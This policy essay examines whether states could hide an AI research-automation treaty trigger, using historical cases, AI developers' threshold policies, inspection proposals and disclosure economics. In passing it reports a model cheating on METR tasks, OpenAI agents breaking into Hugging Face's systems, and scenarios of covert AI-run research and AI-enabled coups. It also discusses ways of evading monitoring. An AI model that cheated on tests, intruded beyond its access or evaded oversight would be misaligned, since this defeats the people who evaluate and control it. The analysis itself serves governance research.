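The Commission blamed weak institutions as well as individuals. It found that Greek officials had unclear responsibilities and few written instructions, which left the statistics exposed to "political pressures and electoral cycles". Estimates of how much AI research is automated would face similar pressure if they came from company employees or civil servants whose superiors wanted a low number. Even without being ordered to lie, these staff might produce a low number just by choosing the most favorable definition each time they had a choice.

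Greece's new government had good reason to expose its predecessor's numbers, since it could blame the old government for the deficit. New leaders of a company or government might reveal a hidden AI crossing for the same reason. But elections come every few years, too rarely to reliably expose a crossing that is hidden for only a few months.

Once the figures came out, rating agencies downgraded Greek debt. In February 2010, the Commission recommended that Greece bring its deficit below 3% by 2012 and began legal proceedings over its failure to report reliable statistics, according to European Sources Online. The finance ministers had been more forgiving of larger countries. In November 2003, they declined to take the next steps the Commission had recommended against France and Germany, whose deficits were openly above the limit.

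### SARS and the duty to notify

The first known case of SARS, a severe and previously unknown lung infection, occurred in the southern Chinese city of Foshan on 16 November 2002, according to a chronology by the WHO (2003). Chinese health officials knew about a strange disease by mid-December and sent experts to investigate in early January. The WHO had heard about outbreaks of influenza in China and asked for information twice in December. It was reassured by a detailed report that showed a normal flu season but did not cover the new disease.

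In February 2003, China told the WHO about an outbreak of the serious respiratory illness later named SARS. Officials continued to understate the outbreak until April, when the disease was spreading through Beijing. The government then dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing and began reporting openly. China had the outbreak under control by June, but SARS infected more than 8,000 people worldwide in total and killed nearly 800.

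Officials concealed SARS because they feared for the local economy and their region's image. They probably had no specific legal duty to report it. The International Health Regulations then in force required governments to notify the WHO only about a short list of diseases, including cholera and plague, and SARS was not listed because it was new. In *The Case Against China*, Reader disagrees, drawing on the regulations and on broader commitments such as the right to health to argue that China was liable for its response.

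If negotiators use a list of AI abilities to define when a treaty's obligations begin, a laboratory might automate research in a way that the list doesn't cover. A government could then say nothing about it without breaking the treaty, as China could about SARS on the narrower reading of its duties.

WHO members replaced the short list in 2005. Under the revised regulations, which took effect in 2007, a government must assess unusual health events by asking four questions: whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on trade and travel. If any two answers are yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. The WHO can also use reports from other sources, such as news media, and ask the government to verify them.

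The new rule would have covered SARS, and it requires a report before anyone is sure how dangerous an event is. But the 24 hours begin only when the government completes its assessment, so a government can gain time by assessing slowly. Governments also still have their original motive for hiding outbreaks, because other countries may respond to an honest report by restricting travel and trade. An AI treaty could also ask for early warnings about possible crossings, but it would have the same weakness if a warning brought an immediate loss.

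### What AI developers have done at their own thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's internal rules, the *Preparedness Framework*, defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches Critical, the rules require OpenAI to stop developing it until the company has specified safeguards strong enough for that level. For self-improvement, Critical means fully automated AI research, which is close to the trigger in the proposed treaties. A group of OpenAI leaders assesses the evidence and makes recommendations, which the company's top leadership can accept or reject.

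OpenAI has reached these levels in cybersecurity. As a precaution, it began treating a model as High in February 2026, though it wasn't certain the model qualified. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

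On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra had reached the Critical risk level under the company's own rules. No model had done so before, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In tests by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI said its safeguards were now good enough to release Astra, with the model's most advanced cyber abilities limited at first to a small group of testers.

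OpenAI took 25 days to go from announcing that its model might have crossed a line to declaring that it had, even though it was working with its own model and test results. An outside panel would probably need longer. If a treaty started a pause only after a definite finding, the pause could therefore begin most of a month late even when the developer was cooperating.

It's harder to tell how much the threshold itself slowed OpenAI. The company had paused some training for two weeks, but linked the pause to an incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited both the incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening its safeguards. On 28 August, four days before declaring Astra Critical, it restarted a large training run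 for future versions of the model, saying that new security requirements were in place.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, also tied stricter safeguards to capability thresholds, and the company promised to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. A model would reach one threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could do the whole job of a remote junior Anthropic researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgments than the company would like.

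Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the pause promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the new version also replaced the two old thresholds for AI research with one. A model now reaches the threshold if it can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. This restates the old policy's higher threshold and drops the lower one, which Anthropic had found hard to rule out. Reaching the lower threshold would have obliged the company to prepare a case explaining how it had reduced the risks of misaligned models to an acceptable level.

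Anthropic made the change publicly and had already committed to publishing risk reports whether or not it crossed the threshold, though the timing looks convenient. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it made the change because capability levels had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected, and because one company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. Williams and Freund report another reason, which is that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, since doing so could bring very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

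Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gives his personal account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He reports that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no realistic way to secure the company's models against state-backed attackers by then without something close to a pause, and he felt that this put "distortive pressure" on its risk assessments. He also thought it would be a mistake for Anthropic to pause while other companies kept going.

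The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy's requirements changed somewhat when they became inconvenient. Williams and Freund also disliked the revision at first, but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't have kept. They point out that the old policy had a clause allowing Anthropic to relax its safeguards if competitors didn't match them. OpenAI's rules contain a similar clause.

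### Why company policies are weak evidence about treaties

Neither company seems to have hidden a crossing, but each had an easier option. A company that writes its own rules can change them when they become too burdensome, as Anthropic did, or judge its own safeguards sufficient, as OpenAI did. It may lose some trust, but no rival cuts off its supplies in response. A state in a treaty would usually need the other parties' consent to change the rules, and leaving might alarm them. Because these open options are so much harder and riskier for a state, hiding a crossing becomes more attractive.

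Declaring a powerful model can also be good for business. OpenAI was about to release Astra, so announcing that the model was dangerously capable also advertised its abilities to customers. But a government that declared under a treaty that an AI line had been crossed would mostly face inspections and a pause. It could also order its companies to keep quiet, or classify their results.

The public record would look much the same if a company had crossed a threshold and hidden it. Only the companies have all their test results, and OpenAI's framework lets its internal safety group decide when a model that may be near Critical needs deeper testing. A company could avoid determining whether a model had crossed a threshold by delaying the necessary tests.

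Anthropic's remarks about incentives may apply more widely. The explanation served the company's interests by justifying its decision to drop a burdensome promise, but other evidence supports it. Anthropic introduced its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low, and nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. It could act despite this uncertainty because the safeguards came at a reasonable cost. OpenAI also acted without certainty when it treated a model as High. When the next threshold could have led to a pause, Anthropic found its assessments under pressure and changed the rule. A state facing a binding pause would feel the same pressure but couldn't change the rule by itself.

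## Could an AI crossing be hidden, and how would others find out?

A state could hide a crossing in two ways. A known laboratory could keep using chips that monitors already watch and say nothing about what its AI systems can do. Or the state could move the work to undeclared compute, meaning AI chips or data centers that nobody has reported to the monitors. Keeping quiet at a known laboratory requires no new infrastructure, whereas a secret data center needs chips, electricity and a building, each of which can attract attention.

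Researchers who study how to check AI agreements have paid plenty of attention to known chips, but mostly to catch offenses other than a hidden crossing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals by purpose, listing 15 kinds for policing monitored chips, 11 for tracking new chips and 8 for finding hidden ones. The measures for monitored chips would mainly show whether a data center was running a prohibited job, such as training a model above a size limit. To detect a crossing, inspectors would instead need to know how much of the research the AI systems were doing.

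### Measuring a crossing

Even people with full access to a laboratory might disagree about whether it had crossed the trigger. A treaty could use a measure called the time horizon, devised by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives a model tasks that take skilled people different amounts of time. If the model succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, its 50% time horizon is ten hours, however long the model itself takes.

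In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. Counting more of those attempts as successes makes the horizon longer.

If a treaty set its trigger at a time horizon of 40 hours, about one working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall well short on the lowest figure and pass easily on the other two. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four doublings. If time horizons doubled every four months, the choice of scoring rule could move the date of a crossing by about a year and a half. A government could defend the strict rule in good faith, because a model that cheats on a test may not be able to do the real work.

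Time horizons also measure performance on test tasks, whereas the trigger would concern what happens in a laboratory. Anthropic has published a more direct measure: by its count, its AI model Claude was "leading" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Yet in its September system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI.

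These two findings can both be true. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast as people would, and the rest continues at the old speed, research as a whole speeds up by this factor:

Speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

When p is 0.26, the speedup can't exceed 1.35, even if the AI does its share instantly, because people still have to do the other 74% of the work.

| Share of the work done by AI | Speedup if AI is 10 times as fast as people | Speedup if AI is instant |
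|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

The formula is crude because it ignores the human supervision that AI-led work may still need and the chance that AI systems would run many more experiments in parallel than people could. But it shows that whether a company has crossed a treaty's trigger depends heavily on how the trigger is worded. By August 2026, Anthropic would have crossed a trigger defined as AI leading a quarter of the research, but in September it would still have been short of one defined as research going twice as fast.

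### How honest uncertainty protects a false denial

When experts can reasonably disagree about whether a milestone has been reached, a lie about it is hard to tell from an honest opinion. Suppose monitors think there is a 50% chance that a laboratory has crossed the trigger, and that 20% of developers would lie about a crossing while the rest would report what they believed. If the milestone is clear, only a liar would deny a crossing that has happened, so a denial lowers the monitors' estimate from 50% to about 17%.

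Now suppose the milestone is so vague that half of the honest developers who have crossed it believe they haven't. A denial then lowers the estimate only to about 38%. The vagueness also makes it harder to punish anyone. If the monitors later prove a crossing, there is only a one in three chance that the denial was a lie, whereas with the clear milestone it would certainly have been one. Other governments would hesitate to impose heavy penalties when the accused had more likely made an honest mistake.

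A false denial would also be easier to maintain if developers published less. Much of what outsiders know about AI research automation comes from figures that companies chose to release, such as Anthropic's 26%. Companies may release such figures today to impress customers and investors or to warn the public. Under a treaty, the same figure could start a pause, and a company could stop publishing it, or never calculate it, without lying. Other governments would notice if a regular series of figures ended, but this wouldn't prove much, because companies also have commercial reasons to keep their progress private.

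### What inspectors could check at a declared site

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), gives the most detailed account of how inspections might work. It draws on 18 expert interviews and the existing literature, and had not yet been peer reviewed. It focuses on uses of thousands of AI chips over several months. For declared work, inspectors would first confirm that a laboratory had produced its models and their outputs in the way it claimed, then confirm test results or other properties of the models. To rule out undeclared work, they would check that the known data centers had no unexplained activity and that nobody had a large hidden stock of chips.

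Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to collect the evidence, which they call layers:

| Layer | What monitors would learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | What the chips have been running | Unsolved technical problems; some chips may need replacing |
| Devices that tap the network | What data the chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
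| Sensors, such as power meters | Whether the declared work accounts for all the activity | Needs secure computers, trusted by both sides, to rerun some of the work |
| Whistleblower programs | What employees choose to report | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Whether people's accounts agree | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | What agents, hacking and intercepted messages reveal | Other countries find it hard to check |

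They argue that each of these layers could verify compliance by itself if fully implemented. But they expect that states could get around the hardware-based layers until the technology improves. The other three could provide some assurance with little preparation.

Chip records would provide only partial evidence of a hidden crossing. They might show which models a laboratory ran and how much computing power it used to run AI systems rather than train new ones. A sharp rise in the computing power used to run AI systems would be suspicious, but it wouldn't show whether a person or an AI system had thought of the experiments.

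Testing the laboratory's models wouldn't settle the matter either. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024), Scher and Thiergart considered how one country could test another's AI model without stealing it and be sure it had the right model. They warned that even if engineers solved both problems, inspectors might be unable to verify many important properties because the science of testing AI was at an early stage. METR's three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that this is still a serious problem.

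Inspectors might learn more by watching how people in the laboratory work. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, wrote the ban proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. In a post answering the objection that countries would cheat, a member of the team suggests placing auditors permanently inside companies that used to do AI research. American nuclear power plants already have government inspectors on site. Under the ban, the auditors would make sure that a company like OpenAI was only building products. Under a treaty with a trigger, they could observe who proposes experiments and who writes the code, or compare how long a sample of projects takes with and without AI. Governments and companies would resist this because the auditors would see the companies' most valuable secrets.

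MIRI also wants laboratories to hand over the code for every training run above a fairly low limit, so that inspectors can catch banned research by looking for methods missing from an approved list. The same records could help to detect a crossing, since inspectors could ask a laboratory to explain a sudden increase in new methods.

A government could refuse to let the inspectors in. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can make refusal itself a violation, and that other states can treat it as a sign of something worse, as they do with nuclear inspections. This works well for a known laboratory, because everyone knows which site the inspectors want to see.

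### Finding undeclared compute

To find hidden chips, monitors can look for the buildings that house them or follow the chips from the factory. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips) draws about 10 megawatts of power and needs unusually large cooling equipment for a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centers larger than this if nobody is trying to hide them. Below that size, the smaller a data center is, the more it resembles an ordinary commercial building.

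The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single analysis of satellite images, which detected every data center in its sample above the limit and missed the four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten warn that monitors couldn't rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively concealed it, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Electricity records would narrow the search but wouldn't be enough to identify a hidden site, because 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide probably draw more than 10 megawatts, and smelters and cryptocurrency mines also use large amounts of power day and night.

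Scher and Thiergart expect monitors to have more success tracking the chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their finest features. Inspectors could count new chips as they left the factory and follow them to a declared data center.

Chips that already exist are harder to account for. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers using public information have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Many of the rest are probably traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, a rough ceiling on how many chips the largest hidden data center could contain. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. A separate effort to map the largest data centers had located only 15% of the chips, though it didn't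 look for smaller sites.

Other estimates concern what a state could hide under a future agreement. In a post, a member of MIRI's team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, but says nobody knows. This assumes that world leaders fear superintelligence enough to accept very intrusive searches. MIRI expects the number to fall as the hidden chips wear out and searches continue.

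AI Futures Project goes into more detail in a scenario where the United States and China agree to monitor each other's AI development. The plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the project's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips using customer records and the visibility of large data centers. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, contributed to the scenario, but the project hasn't officially endorsed his summary.

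A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post from the project, quotes the underlying estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, with a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before the United States had unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the deal and that both governments are competent. A reply from the project's side adds that the median doesn't yet account for detection. This is hard to reconcile with the condition about unambiguous evidence, and it confused the reader too. The estimate may leave out weaker evidence, or the chance of finding the chips later.

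The two accounts also use different totals. In Astral Codex Ten, the missing 1.5% is a share of China's chips, whereas the quoted range is a share of the world's. If China had a tenth of the world's chips, 1.5% of China's chips would be 0.15% of the world's.

These forecasts are all worth comparing with past chip smuggling. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers got between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents past those restrictions by the end of 2025.

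| Estimate | Amount | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten: chips with no known owner | About 1 million chips | Public information, no agreement in force |
| Epoch AI: chips smuggled to China | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents | Export controls, but no inspections in China |
| MIRI: chips that monitors would miss | 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents | A ban with very intrusive searches |
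| AI Futures Project: chips China could divert | Median 1.5 million H100-equivalents | Competent enforcement; diversion starts a year before the deal |
| AI Futures Project: China's covert project in the scenario | About 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of some 200 million worldwide | Start of 2029 |

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 chips have been smuggled into China, about a third of the country's total computing power. That is above the top of MIRI's range, so the range looks optimistic. But these smugglers didn't have to get past inspectors in China, and the chips presumably went to many buyers, not to one secret project. The Chinese government might also be able to find most of the chips if it wanted to declare them. Still, the estimate shows that outsiders can have a fair idea of how many chips are missing without knowing where they are.

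### Could a covert project win?

The earlier estimate that a covert Chinese project would have less than a 10% chance of winning comes from one branch of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The passage, as quoted by a reader on the AI Futures Project blog, limits the estimate to "this particular scenario".

The forecasters' main reason is that a covert project would have too few chips. In the scenario, it has 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, or 0.25% of the world's total. About half of that total goes to AI research and development, so the open projects together have roughly 200 times as much computing power for research. According to Astral Codex Ten, China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the hidden chips. Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting project, made the same argument in a July 2026 interview. According to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox, about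 99% of AI computing power is in large data centers that governments could declare, and a project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones.

Some readers doubt that chips matter this much. One commenter on the announcement of AI Futures Project's plan thinks researchers will probably discover an algorithm so efficient that it produces superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another asks what would happen if somebody made such a discovery while the two countries had inspectors in each other's laboratories. Both governments would know the algorithm, and each could secretly run it. A third reader, commenting on *Additional research for Plan A*, points out that if a human brain does the equivalent of one petaFLOP per second (a quadrillion calculations), 1.5 million H100-equivalents could run well over a million simulated brains. That estimate of the brain's computation is very uncertain,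 and nobody knows how to write the software.

The project answers that algorithms, unlike chips, leak to covert projects. Its plan therefore limits the discovery of better algorithms and lets AI improve mainly by adding chips, which the two governments can count. The same reader asks what would stop a covert project from rediscovering the forbidden algorithms. MIRI cites early evidence for this worry from a study in which about two-thirds of the recent innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. However, the study didn't count the much larger tests that researchers often have to run before they can rely on a new method.

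The forecasters are less sure than a figure of 10% might suggest. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. The timing of monitoring also matters. In the scenario, the deal starts a year before AI can take over all of a laboratory's coding. In the comments, the project's side says that things look very good with this timing, but that covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began after AI could do all the coding.

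A treaty with a trigger would have a serious problem if governments waited until a crossing to start counting chips, because a state would have had years to hide some. The optimistic estimates could apply only if inspectors began counting when the treaty was signed and the trigger started only the pause.

The estimate is also for a harder task than avoiding a pause. To win in the scenario, China has to stay hidden and overtake rivals that have far more chips. A state that wants to avoid a pause doesn't have to overtake anyone. If it already leads, hiding the crossing for a few months may be enough, and it can do this at a known laboratory with all of its declared chips.

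### Would employees give it away?

At a known laboratory, the best evidence could come from insiders, as it did at Biopreparat. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective and can test many different claims. Baker and colleagues are more cautious because it isn't clear how many people would know about a violation or how loyal they would be.

Automation could reduce the number of people who would have to keep the secret. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay posted online, considers several reasons why a company might be unable to automate its way to superintelligence in secret. Foreign spies would probably find out, a large workforce would leak, the company would need huge amounts of electricity, and it would find it much easier to raise money if it worked in public. The essay accepts that these obstacles make secrecy less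 likely but doesn't consider any of them fatal, and it suggests that a company could keep the secret more easily if most of those who knew it were AIs.

A known laboratory faces only two of these obstacles, spies and employees. Its data centers are already visible, so their electricity use doesn't reveal the milestone, and it can raise money on the strength of the products it does sell.

The number of employees who know about a crossing could affect how likely it is to be reported. For a rough calculation, suppose each of them has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in any month, independently of the others. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps a few hundred critical to progress.

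| People who know | Chance of a report within a month | Chance within six months |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 500 | 39% | 95% |
| 50 | 5% | 26% |

If 500 people knew the secret, it would probably come out within a couple of months, but a group of 50 would have a good chance of keeping it for half a year.

The 0.1% figure is invented, and the result depends on it at least as much as on the number of people. Biopreparat had about 30,000 staff and produced its first defector after some 175 months. If all of them had known the secret, the rate would be about one in five million per person per month. At that rate, even 5,000 people would be very unlikely to expose a crossing within a year. The rate would probably be much higher at an American AI company, and legal protection for whistleblowers would raise it further. A government that classified the work and threatened people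 with prison would lower it.

The level of automation stated in the treaty also affects how many people would know it had been reached. If the trigger came when AI systems did half of the research, people would still be doing the other half, and many of them would notice how their jobs had changed. But it would also be easier to dispute whether the trigger had been reached while people and AI systems were sharing the work. If the trigger came at full automation, a few managers and security staff might be the only people with an up-to-date view. Some of the researchers whom AI had replaced would probably leave the company, and they could at least describe what it was like when they left.

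MIRI's plan for monitoring research depends heavily on human researchers remaining necessary. Its author guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier AI, algorithms would improve at only about a third of today's pace. Monitors could therefore accomplish a lot by tracking 500 people. Once AI systems can do the research, tracking people loses most of its value, which the author gives as a main reason to reach an agreement soon.

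Automation may also change who is in charge of the remaining staff. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. The risks it identifies include exclusive access to powerful systems within a leading AI project and AI systems that are loyal to the heads of an institution. A laboratory run this way would have few employees able to object, and its large AI workforce would not do so. Forethought recommends more transparency and wider access to the systems, which would also allow more people to notice a crossing.

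AI systems might conceivably provide evidence of a hidden crossing. Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments could agree on principles for AI systems that do a large share of intellectual work, including a refusal to help violate international agreements. They think developers could probably build this into current systems with a few years of research and a lot of effort, but that it might be extremely difficult with more capable ones. Inspectors would also have to check that the laboratory was doing its research with the model that had the agreed principles, not another version without them.

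## How does the chance of detection change what the promise is worth?

A state that has promised to declare when it reaches the milestone will be silent for most of the treaty's life, because it will have nothing to declare. Rivals that trust this silence can keep to an ordinary pace of research. Those that don't will probably race ahead as a precaution, as they might have done without a treaty.

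### When silence amounts to a confession

Two economists showed in 1981 that silence can reveal what someone is hiding. One of them, Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may be vague about it, but can't lie. If the seller promises "at least six" apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the seller promises nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty. The seller can foresee this and does best by stating the true number.

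Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't falsify them. If reporting costs nothing and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer should show "extreme skepticism" and assume that the missing facts are very unfavorable.

When a treaty's obligations begin at a research milestone, a state that hasn't reached it would normally want its rivals to know. If such states could easily prove this, they would, so rivals could infer that any state without proof had reached the milestone.

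AI research doesn't fit these assumptions well. Grossman contrasts easily checked facts, such as a diamond's weight, with claims too vague to verify, such as a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A government's claim that AI systems do less than half of a laboratory's research is closer to the doctor's claim. The argument also works only if the silent party knows the truth and everyone else knows that it does. A government can't disclose that the milestone has been reached if its leading company has hidden this from it.

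Grossman suggests that when buyers can't check a product's quality, the seller can offer a warranty against something buyers can observe, such as a car breaking down. A state could similarly agree to a penalty if later evidence showed that it had reached the milestone and hidden it. But the warranty would be worth little if the state had pulled so far ahead by then that nobody could enforce the penalty.

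People may also be less suspicious than they should be in theory. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* describes laboratory experiments by the economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, in which people disclosed favorable information and withheld the rest. They could gain by doing this only if the other side trusted them too much. Intelligence agencies are expected to be suspicious as part of their work, so they may be more likely to be too suspicious.

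### A worked example

When a state can't prove that it hasn't reached the milestone, its rivals have to estimate the chance that it has. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a rival starts with an estimate of 30% and believes that a state that reaches the milestone hides it half the time. Suppose also that monitors never raise a false alarm.

In 1,000 such cases, 700 states haven't crossed, 150 have crossed and declared it, and 150 are hiding a crossing. If monitors detect 60% of the hidden crossings, they find 90 and miss 60. The rival therefore hears nothing in 760 cases, and in 60 of them, or 7.9%, the state is hiding a crossing.

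| Chance of detecting a hidden crossing | Hidden crossings missed | Cases in which the rival hears nothing | Chance of a hidden crossing, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 150 | 850 | 17.6% |
| 20% | 120 | 820 | 14.6% |
| 60% | 60 | 760 | 7.9% |
| 90% | 15 | 715 | 2.1% |

Silence is somewhat reassuring even without any detection, because half of the states that crossed would have said so. If the rival believed that every state would hide a crossing, silence without detection would leave its estimate at 30%.

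Whether 7.9% is low enough depends on what the rival could lose. Suppose it loses 10 units if it races ahead as a precaution, which fully protects it, and 100 if it trusts a state that is hiding a crossing. Trusting is then better only if the chance of a hidden crossing is below 10%. With 60% detection, the rival expects to lose 7.9 units by trusting, so the promise reduces its expected loss by 2.1. With 20% detection, it would expect to lose 14.6 by trusting, so it takes the precaution anyway and the promise is worth nothing to it. The promise becomes useful once detection reaches about 48%.

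Better detection would also discourage hiding. In the earlier model, a state hides only if the monthly rate of exposure is low enough. If raising detection from 20% to 60% also reduced the share of crossings that states hid from 50% to 20%, the chance that a silence meant a hidden crossing would fall from 14.6% to 3.3%.

The same example shows what happens as proof becomes easier. Keep detection at 20%, and suppose that some of the states that haven't crossed can prove it and do:

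| Share of states that haven't crossed and can prove it | Chance of a hidden crossing, given silence and no proof |
|---|---|
| 0% | 14.6% |
| 50% | 25.5% |
| 90% | 63% |
| 100% | 100% |

The bottom row is Grossman's result. The row above shows a danger in applying his reasoning too early. Even when nine out of ten of these states can clear themselves, more than a third of the states that offer no proof have done nothing wrong.

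False alarms make detection less useful. Monitors might notice a laboratory running far more AI systems than before and suspect a crossing, when the cause was a popular new product. Suppose they wrongly accuse 5% of the states that haven't crossed, or 35 in the 1,000 cases. With 60% detection, they make 90 correct accusations, so 72% of their accusations are correct. With 20% detection, they make only 30 correct accusations, so more than half of their accusations are wrong.

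False alarms barely change the chance of a hidden crossing when monitors have raised no alarm. It rises only from 7.9% to 8.3% in one case and from 14.6% to 15.3% in the other. False alarms matter more when governments must decide whether to act. If the 5% false-alarm rate were monthly, a state that never crossed would have a 46% chance of at least one false accusation in a year, and it might have no way to clear itself. Monitors could wait for stronger evidence before accusing anyone, but then they would miss more real crossings.

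### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspections could improve these numbers, but a state that has nothing to hide about the trigger may still refuse them. Inspectors would also see other things, and what they learn could help their government in a war or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem has prevented many arms control agreements, because no agreement is possible if the monitoring needed to deter cheating would reveal too much.

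In their model, one state might secretly arm and another monitors it. Leaving out the discount they apply to future payoffs, the first state keeps its promise if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects it. S is the largest reward the other state can offer for complying, G is the gain from becoming armed compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

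As an invented example, let S = 10, G = 50 and k = 1. If the effort has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, monitors need at least a 33% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, they need at least 87.5%. Suppose also that monitoring with more than a 50% chance of detection would expose so many secrets that the monitoring state would rather exploit them than keep the agreement. An agreement is then possible when the chance of success is 10%, but not when it is 20%. If automation speeds up AI research, states might need more intrusive inspections at the time when they have the most to protect.

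Monitoring is easier in Coe and Vaynman's model than it would be under an AI treaty, in one respect. They assume that a newly armed state reveals its success at once to gain bargaining power, whereas a state avoiding treaty obligations would want to hide that it had reached the milestone. They also leave out false alarms. They say a modest number wouldn't change their main results, but a large number would make agreements harder to sustain because a state could comply and still be punished.

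Their historical evidence includes a reason for secrecy that could apply to countries lagging in AI. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its armed forces partly because some of its stocks of war material were dangerously low. The head of the navy worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". If France saw how weak Britain was, it might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. A state far from the milestone might likewise want its rivals to think it was close.

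States have sometimes found a way around the problem. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, but American officials later realized that they couldn't accept the same inspections. Negotiators settled on more limited access for the INF Treaty, which the two countries signed in 1987. A sensor at a missile factory could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.

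Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the danger, concluding that their military opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. This is a reason to be cautious about the whole theory, because officials who dislike an agreement can always claim that inspections would expose vital secrets. AI companies could make the same claim about trade secrets.

### Why AI is a hard case

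Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) explains why the problem is worse for some technologies than for others. The difference depends on how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need to look more closely when the uses look alike, but if the technology is widely used, a close look also reveals more about other military and economic activities.

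They tested this on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some technologies changed over time, which gave them 29 cases:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses look different | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements faced few obstacles | Warships: states relied on their own intelligence |
| Military and civilian uses look alike | Nuclear technology: states accepted intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

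Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". The only agreement they found in it was the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union violated through Biopreparat.

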